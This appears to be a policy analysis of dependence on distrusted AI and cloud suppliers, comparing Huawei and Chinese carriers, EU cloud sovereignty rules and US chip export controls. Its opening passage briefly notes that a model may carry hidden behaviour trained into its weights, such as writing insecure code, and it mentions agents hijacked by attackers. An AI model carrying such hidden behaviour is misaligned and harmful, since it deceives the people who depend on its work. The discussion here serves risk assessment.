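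Isolating a model does not remove hidden behaviour trained into its weights. The model could still write insecure code, which would cause harm once a programmer copied it to another system. An isolated model is therefore safest where people check its answers before using them. Isolation also makes the customer responsible for fixing the model's faults, as a telecom operator would be if it bought base stations but didn't let the vendor's engineers service them.

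The main obstacle is the cost of the hardware. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so it can't hold the whole model. Many customers rent instead, and Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 on their own clouds within two weeks of its release. Renting keeps the customer's requests away from DeepSeek, but it lets the cloud provider read them or end the service.

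### Keeping a model away from sensitive tasks

An organisation might let staff use a less trusted model to summarise public documents but not to handle personnel files or control machinery. Congress has similarly barred contractors from using DeepSeek's models in Pentagon work but not in other work.

The Australian objection is stronger here because information moves between tasks more easily than equipment moves around a phone network. A programmer might use the model to write code for a harmless website, then reuse that code in a payroll system. An assistant approved for scheduling meetings needs access to calendars, which can show who is negotiating with whom. As agents that use other software take on more of the work, it becomes harder to judge from a task's name what the model can reach.

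Britain's approach of listing functions suggests a better rule. An organisation can decide which data a model may read and which systems it may change, and enforce those limits through the accounts it gives the model. The administrator account that reached 100,000 routers shows the risk of giving an agent broad access for convenience. Narrow access also helps when the developer is honest, because an attacker who hijacks the agent gets only the agent's access.

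Limiting a model's tasks reduces dependence on its developer less than it reduces other risks. A company could keep a model away from all its secrets and still be unable to answer customers' questions the day the developer withdraws it.

### Capping reliance on one supplier

A cap on a supplier's share could work better for AI than it did for base stations. If a third of an operator's masts fail, the others are often too far away to cover the same streets. A customer that has already tested a second AI model can redirect requests to it in minutes, if that model's supplier has spare capacity. If a supplier that handles 35 percent of the work disappears, the others must go from doing 65 percent of the work to doing all of it, an increase of about 54 percent. Without enough spare capacity, the cap would limit the initial failure, but the remaining suppliers would then be overloaded.

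A supplier's share is harder to count in AI than it was for masts. Products with different names may use the same model, and different models may run in the same cloud or on the same make of chip. The revised British code has a sensible test for this, which is whether equipment shares a supply chain risk, whatever its label. An AI buyer would need separate counts for models, clouds and chips. The NCSC's rule against two high-risk vendors in one network also applies well to AI, since splitting work between DeepSeek and Alibaba does little to protect a customer worried about an order from the Chinese government to its suppliers.

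A cap offers little protection from espionage and can increase the risk. Each additional supplier that runs its own service receives some of the customer's data and gives thieves another company to break into. A customer worried mainly about secrecy might reasonably prefer one well-isolated model to three online services, even though it would have no immediate replacement if that model failed.

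## Cloud providers and control after the sale

A customer that can't afford to run a large model on its own servers has to use somebody else's. Huawei's critics feared that the company would use an update or a maintenance login to get back into equipment it had already sold. A cloud provider already has access because it operates the machines. Its position is much like that of a telecom carrier, which runs a network and carries other people's calls and data.

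A cloud provider can usually read more of its customers' data than a carrier can. Encryption can hide a message from carriers, but a server normally has to decrypt a question before an AI model can answer it. The closest telecom precedent is therefore the American treatment of Chinese state-owned carriers, which sold a service, rather than of Huawei, which sold equipment.

### Refusing and revoking carriers' licences

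Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a carrier needs the FCC's permission to carry calls and data between American states or to other countries. The FCC must decide whether the service meets the "public convenience and necessity". It treats national security as part of that test, and for more than 20 years it has asked security agencies for advice on foreign owners. The test is much looser than the supply chain laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic because it doesn't require officials to find a risk of sabotage or manipulation.

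China Mobile applied to the FCC in 2011 for permission to provide telecom services. In 2018 the agencies recommended a refusal, the first time they had done so on security grounds, according to the FCC (2019), and all five commissioners agreed the following May. The FCC has also revoked existing licences. China Telecom had held one since 2001, but the FCC revoked it in 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services it covered. In 2022 it also revoked the permissions of China Unicom and two smaller Chinese-owned carriers, Pacific Networks and ComNet. The FCC was still refusing applicants in July 2026, when it denied Digitalsystem Technology, an American firm with Chinese links, permission to provide telecom services, according to the South China Morning Post's *FCC denies US firm with Chinese links approval to provide telecoms services* (2026).

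The evidence of state control was much stronger for China Telecom than for Huawei. According to the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), China Telecom did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it. Its parent company had amended its articles of association to set up Communist Party organisations that advised the board. Most of the parent's directors and officers also held posts at the state-owned company above it.

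China Telecom also didn't dispute that it could collect customers' call records, read their unencrypted traffic, and interrupt that traffic or send it through China. These abilities come with running a network, so the FCC didn't need to look for a backdoor.

### Why China Telecom's promises were not enough

China Telecom had been operating under promises it made to the American government in a three-page letter in 2007. It had agreed to take "all practicable measures" to prevent outsiders from accessing American records, and to tell security agencies whenever it applied to the FCC.

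The FCC found that China Telecom had broken both promises. The company had stored some American records abroad in 2013 and 2014 but did not tell the government until 2016. In 2021, staff in China could still open American records through a shared database. The company had also failed to mention two applications for codes used to route international calls. In March 2019, officials asked for logs showing which foreign affiliates had looked at American records. China Telecom replied that getting them would take "significant manpower and time", according to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021). The FCC concluded that the company had not kept the logs that the company's own rules required.

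Some of these breaches were minor, and China Telecom argued that the unreported applications were trivial. The missing logs mattered more because nobody could check the main promise without them. Huawei paid HCSEC's inspectors, but British officials oversaw their work and received their findings directly. The American agencies relied mostly on what China Telecom told them. In Axios' *FCC blocks China Mobile from operating in U.S. over national security concerns* (2019), an official likewise said that such agreements need a baseline of trust, which was absent with China Mobile.

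This reasoning leaves a state-owned company almost no way to keep its licence, because if ownership by the Chinese government destroys trust, a better-written promise will not restore it. China Telecom seemed to concede this in court when it argued that nothing it did could satisfy the FCC. The judges took that argument as a reason not to give the company another chance to comply.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation unanimously in December 2022. It held that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize" and that judges should respect the government's conclusions about national security. China Telecom had wanted a live hearing, but the court thought two rounds of written arguments were enough because the company disputed so few of the facts. The judges relied only on the public evidence. The D.C. Circuit (2023) rejected a similar challenge from Pacific Networks and ComNet, and the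 Ninth Circuit ruled against China Unicom in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one judge dissenting.

Judges Katsas and Henderson, who disagreed about Anthropic in 2026, had both joined the China Telecom ruling. On Henderson's view, the two cases are easy to reconcile because the FCC applied a broad public interest test to a company owned by a foreign state, while the Pentagon applied a narrower definition to a company that no foreign state controlled.

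### The equipment that stayed in American data centres

Losing a licence stopped the carriers from selling the services it covered, but they could still rent space in data centres, own routers, connect them to other companies' networks and sell private connections to businesses. They still sell networking and cloud services in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026).

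The House Select Committee on China disclosed the full extent of the Chinese carriers' presence in the United States in August 2026, in *Stranger Pings* (2026). China Telecom had kept network equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, and Huawei had made about a quarter of its transmission hardware. China Mobile, which never had a licence, was present in 27 facilities, according to the summary in ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. China Unicom's American subsidiary depended on its parent's systems, but one of its compliance officers testified that it could not guarantee that the parent would obey American law. China Telecom's subsidiary kept no logs of traffic flows, so it couldn't tell afterwards where data had gone.

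Routing is the most worrying part of this. Network operators announce which internet addresses they can reach, and other operators mostly accept these announcements on trust. If an operator announces someone else's addresses, it can pull traffic meant for those addresses onto its own equipment. The committee counted 108,891 cases between January 2018 and May 2025 in which Chinese and Hong Kong networks announced American addresses without permission. The count includes many networks besides those of the three carriers, and the committee did not claim that every case was deliberate. Engineers also make such announcements by mistake. Some cases would have happened without any Chinese equipment in the United States, because a network abroad can make a false announcement.

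The FCC is trying to close the gap. In April 2026 it proposed, in *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), to stop American carriers from connecting their networks to those of companies on the Covered List, and asked whether the ban should extend to those companies' data centres. China Unicom objected that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries, and an American telecom trade group also filed objections (Qi, 2026, *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*). On 19 November the commissioners took a smaller step and barred the three carriers from obtaining American phone numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

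Cloud regulators could easily repeat the FCC's mistake. The FCC's licence covered a legal category of service, and the carriers moved their business into related categories. An AI service combines rented servers, network connections, storage and access to a model, and a provider barred from selling one of these could go on selling the rest. American regulators also have less power over cloud providers than over carriers, because a cloud provider doesn't need a section 214 licence that the FCC could revoke.

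### American orders and European data

European governments have a similar worry about Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 percent in 2017 to around 15 percent in 2022, according to the Commission's figures.

The first fear is that American authorities could read European data. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft fought the demand up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the case in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores the data. Keeping data in Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect it from American demands if an American company controls the data centre.

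The United States differs from China in important ways. American investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages in a criminal case, and the provider can challenge it. Intelligence agencies have had wider powers over foreigners' data, which is one reason the EU's highest court struck down a transatlantic data agreement in 2020. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

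### When a provider cuts off service

The second fear is that the US government could order a provider to stop serving someone. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, which does not rule out that it disconnected Khan.

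Such cut-offs can also happen without American sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. In September, without any government order, Microsoft also withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A customer therefore has to consider the provider's own policies and every government the provider obeys.

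To reassure Europeans, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost. Customers can enforce this promise, but Microsoft would still have to obey a valid American order if its court challenge failed. The partners could then use the code only if they had enough engineers and servers to run it.

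### French rules and the stalled European certificate

France has gone furthest in turning these fears into rules. Its cyber security agency, ANSSI, awards a label called SecNumCloud to cloud services that pass demanding technical tests. In 2022 the agency added requirements to protect against foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent each or 39 percent together. A French law of 2024 requires state bodies to use clouds with this kind of protection for particularly sensitive data.

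The label permits American technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence firm Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France and received the label in December 2025. An American order to Google should not give access to data that Thales's staff control. But S3NS still relies on Google for new versions of the software, so it is better protected against espionage than against a long interruption of updates.

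France wanted the same protection in a European cloud security certificate. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, published a first draft in December 2020. Later drafts reserved the highest level for providers with European headquarters and owners. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected that this would shut out good suppliers and upset the United States. In March 2024 a new draft dropped the ownership rules, and 18 European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, protested. Governments had still not agreed on the scheme in June 2026.

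The delay came from trying to answer a technical question and a political one with the same certificate. Technical auditors can check whether a provider encrypts its disks and patches its servers, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a foreign government might force the provider to cut off a ministry.

### The Commission's four levels

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to address the political question. The Act would sort the clouds that public bodies use into four levels, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes in detail.

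| Level | Who could qualify | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | European and foreign providers | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; foreign-controlled providers must have no duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | European providers, and foreign ones with extra safeguards | All operating staff in the EU; the European certificate; source code audits of foreign software; protection from foreign data access and sanctions |
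| 3 | Providers owned and controlled in the EU, or from approved countries | An approved country must protect personal data adequately, have an open cloud market and be unable to make providers disrupt service |
| 4 | Only providers under European control | A certificate of at least "high" level; control over all software, with no foreign control over its development |

Nearly every cloud used by the public sector would have to reach level 1. Governments could require a higher level after a risk assessment, but only for services that help preserve public order in sectors such as energy, health and defence.

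Some American providers can legally meet level 1 of these standards, although Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that none can meet the standards. Whether they can meet level 2 is unsettled, and depends largely on whether a provider must make foreign access impossible or only take reasonable measures against it. They seem unable to meet level 3, because the US government can use sanctions to make a provider stop serving a customer. Even a European company running Google's software would probably fail level 4.

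Irion (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. This is plausible, because the higher levels apply only where governments ask for them, and a ministry that already depends on Microsoft has a reason to judge its own risk as low. Governments could also reach different conclusions about the same kind of service, as they did with the 5G toolbox.

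The bill is still some way from becoming law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as in progress on 18 November. The revised Cybersecurity Act would work alongside it, letting the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in 18 sectors, including cloud services. Member states have dropped the power to designate whole countries, so a Chinese cloud company would have to be judged individually. The think tank RUSI complains that the revision doesn't clearly define a high-risk vendor, according to SC Media UK's *EU urged to strengthen risk assessment for critical infrastructure vendors*.

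### Chinese clouds that run AI models

The lowest level of the cloud bill may be hardest on Chinese companies. Alibaba or Huawei could hardly guarantee that they have no duty to report software flaws to the state, because China's rules require such reports. The Commission could therefore keep Chinese cloud providers out of most European public services without naming China.

So far, governments have mostly acted against AI services and paid less attention to the cloud providers they rely on. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the regulator told it to have the data deleted. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app in Germany because it unlawfully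 sent personal data to China. Both regulators used privacy law, which let them act without deciding whether DeepSeek was spying.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that researchers had found code in DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, one of the carriers in the earlier telecom disputes. The researchers did not see the code send any information during their tests in North America, but they could not rule out that it did so for other users.

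American officials have examined Chinese cloud providers without reaching a public decision. Reuters reported in January 2022 that the Commerce Department was reviewing Alibaba's cloud business to find out whether Beijing could get American customers' data or cut off their access to it. The department had announced no restrictions by the time President Biden left office three years later. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that alleged Alibaba gave the Chinese military customer data and helped it target the United States. Alibaba called the claims false, and the newspaper could not verify them.

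Other governments have invited Chinese cloud providers in. In 2022, Saudi Arabia set up a joint venture between its state-controlled telecom company and Alibaba. A local partner can run the data centre and answer to local courts, but its independence depends on who administers the software. Being a local company does not guarantee independence, as the case of China Telecom's American subsidiary shows.

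### Safeguards and the harms they address

Customers can protect themselves without new legislation, for example by having a company under local control run the foreign provider's software, as S3NS does. This helps mainly against espionage and foreign court orders. It protects against a shutdown only if the system can run without contacting the foreign provider. In May 2025 the IT company of Germany's armed forces ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in its own data centres with no outside connection. That version still needs updates from outside, so the customer remains dependent on the provider in the long run.

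Encryption keys are a cheaper safeguard against espionage. If the customer keeps the key on its own hardware, a provider that receives an American order can hand over only scrambled files. This works well for backups and archives but badly for AI, because the chips need the unscrambled question to compute an answer. Some processors can decrypt data inside a sealed area that the provider's staff can't read, which reduces the problem but requires trust in the chipmaker. Keys also don't stop a provider from shutting off service, and a customer that loses its key can no longer read its data.

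Customers need an exit plan to deal with disruption and dependence. European banks have had to keep one for their critical technology suppliers since January 2025. A useful plan covers where the data will go, in what format, who will rebuild the applications and how long that will take. A provider can close an account much faster than a customer can move out, so the customer needs to keep a recent copy of the data elsewhere. The customer also needs to rehearse the plan, because otherwise its estimates of migration costs are mostly guesses.

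A second provider shortens the interruption further if it already runs a working copy of the service. A European ministry that uses both Amazon and Microsoft this way is well protected against a technical failure at either company, but one set of American sanctions could cut it off from both.

### Whether the rules add cost without security

American providers and their allies reply that ownership rules cost money and add no security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the cloud bill discriminatory and warns that it will fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

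Neither European ownership nor the size of the American providers guarantees that a cloud is well run. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre belonging to OVHcloud, the largest European provider, and some customers permanently lost data because their backups were on the same site. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of senior American officials, and a US government review found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

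Requiring data to stay in Europe does little to protect it from foreign court orders, since the CLOUD Act applies wherever the data is. A rule that the company and its staff be under European control protects the data much more, because it leaves no one whom an American judge could order to hand it over. Better patching can't provide this protection. The providers' argument therefore holds against much of level 1 but not against levels 3 and 4.

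Their complaint about protectionism is strongest against another part of the bill, which would require public buyers to give credit for technology developed or made in the EU, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. A provider could earn those points by doing research in Europe while remaining fully exposed to American orders. European companies also have an interest in this preference. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large European telecom operators, supports the bill, asks for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements and wants public demand to create market opportunities for European providers.

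The rules will almost certainly raise costs, since separate European staff, source code audits and a smaller choice of suppliers are all expensive. The expense is easiest to justify for services a country could not go a week without, such as hospital records or power grid control. For a town's library catalogue, an ordinary American cloud with a tested backup elsewhere would probably be enough.

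## Cutting a rival off from advanced chips

Export controls restrict what a distrusted supplier can buy, while bans, removal orders and ownership rules restrict what it can sell. Phones, base stations and AI data centres all need advanced chips, and the few companies that make these chips use American machines and software. The United States can therefore cut off even a company with no American customers. It cut off Huawei this way in 2020, and has used the same method since 2022 to slow Chinese AI.

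### One phone chip under three sets of rules

In 2019 Huawei's best phones ran on Kirin processors. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chips with American software, and TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made them in Taiwanese factories that relied on American machines.

A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, explains in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that the committee can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. To list an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted against American security or foreign policy, or might. The committee listed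 Huawei in May 2019, citing the criminal charges in Brooklyn, and by August 2020 it had also listed 152 of Huawei's foreign affiliates. Anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules then needed a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.

Adding Huawei to the Entity List didn't stop production of its Kirin chips. American export rules covered goods made in the United States, and foreign goods only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of their value. The Kirin chips were made in Taiwan and contained very little American content, so the rules didn't cover them, even though nobody could have made them without American tools.

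The Bureau dealt with this by extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The new version, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), took effect on 15 May 2020. It covered any chip that Huawei had designed and a foreign factory made for it with essential equipment derived from American technology. The rule applied even if that equipment came from another country or was used only to test the chips. TSMC could finish the chips it had already started, but had to ship them before 14 September.

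Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. MediaTek, a Taiwanese firm, could sell it a finished processor that TSMC had made on the same machines. On 17 August the Bureau closed this gap by applying its restrictions regardless of who had designed the chip.

| Chip Huawei wants | From May 2019 | From 15 May 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
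| Huawei's own design, made in Taiwan | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| MediaTek's design, made in Taiwan | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |

The Bureau said it would normally refuse licences for items for 5G but would consider them for chips that supported only 4G or older technology. The American company Qualcomm later received one for such chips.

The August rule also ended a temporary licence that had let suppliers support Huawei equipment already in use. Companies had warned the Bureau that without this licence, owners of Huawei phones might stop receiving security patches. The Bureau kept only the part that let companies research and report security flaws. Rural American carriers still running Huawei networks had wanted more time, and the programme to pay for replacing those networks had barely begun.

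### How sanctions undid British inspection

The sanctions also affected HCSEC, the British centre that inspected Huawei's code. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the Entity List. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the listing had delayed or blocked some purchases of testing tools and equipment in 2019, though the inspectors kept to their schedule.

Changes to the products were a bigger problem. Huawei had begun replacing American components with parts designed elsewhere, and the inspectors started examining the new versions at the end of 2019. They expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence. The board warned that the extra work might reduce the number of products the inspectors could examine, and therefore the number that British operators could use. The listing had probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old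 operating system on many of its circuit boards.

British officials knew about the 2019 listing when they approved a limited role for Huawei in January 2020. The May rule changed their assessment because it threatened the supply of chips for every future Huawei product. In new advice quoted by Baker McKenzie, the National Cyber Security Centre judged it "very unlikely" that Huawei could keep using American technology as before. Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips from suppliers that British inspectors had never assessed. Ministers announced the ban on 14 July, 60 days after the rule took effect.

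Ministers also had other reasons. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, points to American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. Many Conservative MPs also wanted a ban. Days after the announcement, the Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that geopolitics had played a part. The technical problem was real, since inspectors had been reporting it before the May rule, but it also let ministers reverse their decision without admitting it had been wrong.

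Washington had spent more than a year trying to convince Britain that Huawei was too dangerous to use. It succeeded by imposing sanctions that disrupted Huawei's supply of parts, which made the company's products harder to inspect. Britain had relied on inspection as its safeguard, and that required a stable supply of parts that Britain didn't control. A government that inspects Chinese AI servers today would face the same difficulty if new sanctions forced the maker to change the chips or memory inside.

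### Huawei's losses and recovery

Huawei doesn't publish its phone revenue separately. Its consumer business consists mostly of phones but also sells products such as laptops and watches.

| Revenue, billion yuan | 2020 | Low point | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 891 | 637 (2021) | 862 |
| Consumer business | 483 | 215 (2022) | 339 |

Huawei's total revenue fell by 29 percent in a year, and its consumer revenue by 56 percent in two. Some of that fall came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because the sanctions had left the brand without chips. By 2025 total revenue was back to about 880 billion yuan, just below its peak, not adjusted for inflation. Phone sales recovered less. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones worldwide in 2019, including Honor's. In 2025 it shipped about 47 million in China, the most of any company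 there according to the research firm IDC, but it sold few elsewhere.

The sanctions did most of their damage to Huawei's phone business, which few security officials had worried about. Governments had been worried about the network business, where revenue from telecom operators fell by only 7 percent in 2021. Huawei sells far fewer base stations than phones, so a stockpile of base station chips lasts much longer, and Chinese operators kept buying.

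In August 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by releasing the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new Kirin processor. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, which are faster or use less power.) SMIC did this without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead used older machines and printed the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

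The recovery was impressive, but TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, and Huawei's last phone chip made in Taiwan, in 2020, had used a 5-nanometre process. TechInsights examined Huawei's newest phone chip in December 2025 and found that SMIC's process was still less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres.

Huawei's AI chips, called Ascend, have a similar history. TSMC made the first advanced model in 2019, and SMIC took over after the cut-off. But in October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made component inside a newer Ascend chip. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that wasn't on the Entity List at the time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported officials' estimate that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these components. The Foreign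 Direct Product Rule had covered them since 2020, but a factory can refuse such an order only if it knows the chips are for Huawei.

### From one company to a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China, not just to named companies. It again used the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so the restrictions applied to chips that TSMC made in Taiwan for Nvidia. It also restricted sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

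Nvidia responded by designing chips that only just complied. The 2022 limits applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its models and sold those in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules so that the limits no longer depended on connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

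The limits use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's TPP is about 2,400.

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* capped AI chip sales abroad and introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the caps. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued the same month, responded to cases like Sophgo's. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer is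 on an approved list or there is other evidence to the contrary.

President Trump then loosened the controls on direct sales. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips whose TPP is below 21,000 and whose memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so it covers the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200.

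According to the Federal Register (2026), officials would still normally refuse a licence for a Chinese company's operations outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Singapore. This arrangement makes more sense as a way to collect the 25 percent tariff that the government charges when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China than as a policy meant purely to limit China's computing power.

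### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use American chips without importing any. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers trained a model there on the data from the drives and took the results home. The Financial Times reported that November that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

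Renting advanced chips to Chinese customers over the internet was generally legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 official opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Officials were then mostly thinking about goods and software crossing borders. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (June 2026), a lawyer's note, shows that the government already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

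On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close the remote access gap. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write one of the Bureau's rules. The announcement followed a scandal over the relationship between Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to Nvidia chips, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

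The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule still regulates chips rather than their rental. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The operator of a data centre that was already doing this has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is credible because the operator will want to buy newer chips.

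The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The engineers' 300 rented servers would have been well over it if each held the usual eight chips of the H200's generation. The rule would slow the training of a model like DeepSeek's V3 but not prevent it. DeepSeek trained V3 on a version of Nvidia's chip with the same processing performance as the H200 but slower connections. The training took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would be about five months on 760 such chips. Training the best models of 2026 takes far more computing power.

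Data centres count together towards the threshold if their operators have linked them to share work. A Chinese company could still rent from several unlinked data centres that each stay below it. Renting this way would be awkward for training a model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it would suit running a finished model for millions of users. The recommendation systems of online shops and social networks are exempt, so ByteDance can still rent chips to choose videos for TikTok's users. Officials will have trouble checking that a customer uses the chips only for recommendations.

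Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see an unusually high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporters file regular reports. A Malaysian cloud company is therefore subject to a licence requirement that Microsoft's data centre in Malaysia can avoid, which supports the worry in many countries that American security rules also protect American cloud providers. The same rule formally removed most of the Biden framework, including its unenforced control on model weights.

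### Checking who the customer is

Governments could recognise a Huawei base station from its label, but a cloud company sees only an account, a payment and a stream of computing jobs. To follow the November rule, it has to find out who ultimately owns each customer. The text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries.

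Banks have done similar checks on their customers for decades, and criminals still get past them with shell companies. A Chinese AI company could rent through a reseller in Singapore or Dubai that buys computing power for many clients and doesn't name them. A start-up could move its headquarters out of China while keeping its engineers there. A data centre can look for clues, such as logins from Beijing or a new customer that suddenly wants a thousand chips, but inspecting the computing jobs would mean reading its customers' confidential work.

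Controls need both location checks, which can show whether a chip has left Malaysia, and customer checks, which can catch someone in China using it over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models. Providers complained about the cost and the loss of privacy, and the department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. The November rule reaches foreign data centres more directly, because they cannot easily replace American chips.

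Cloud companies also have a legal problem with past rental arrangements, because many had relied on the old opinion that renting was not an export. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule includes "contestable" claims about whether some of those arrangements were legal.

### Why DeepSeek is not on the Entity List

In 2025 the committee that controls the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off on listing them for fear of provoking Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). An American official had accused DeepSeek in 2025 of helping China's military and intelligence services.

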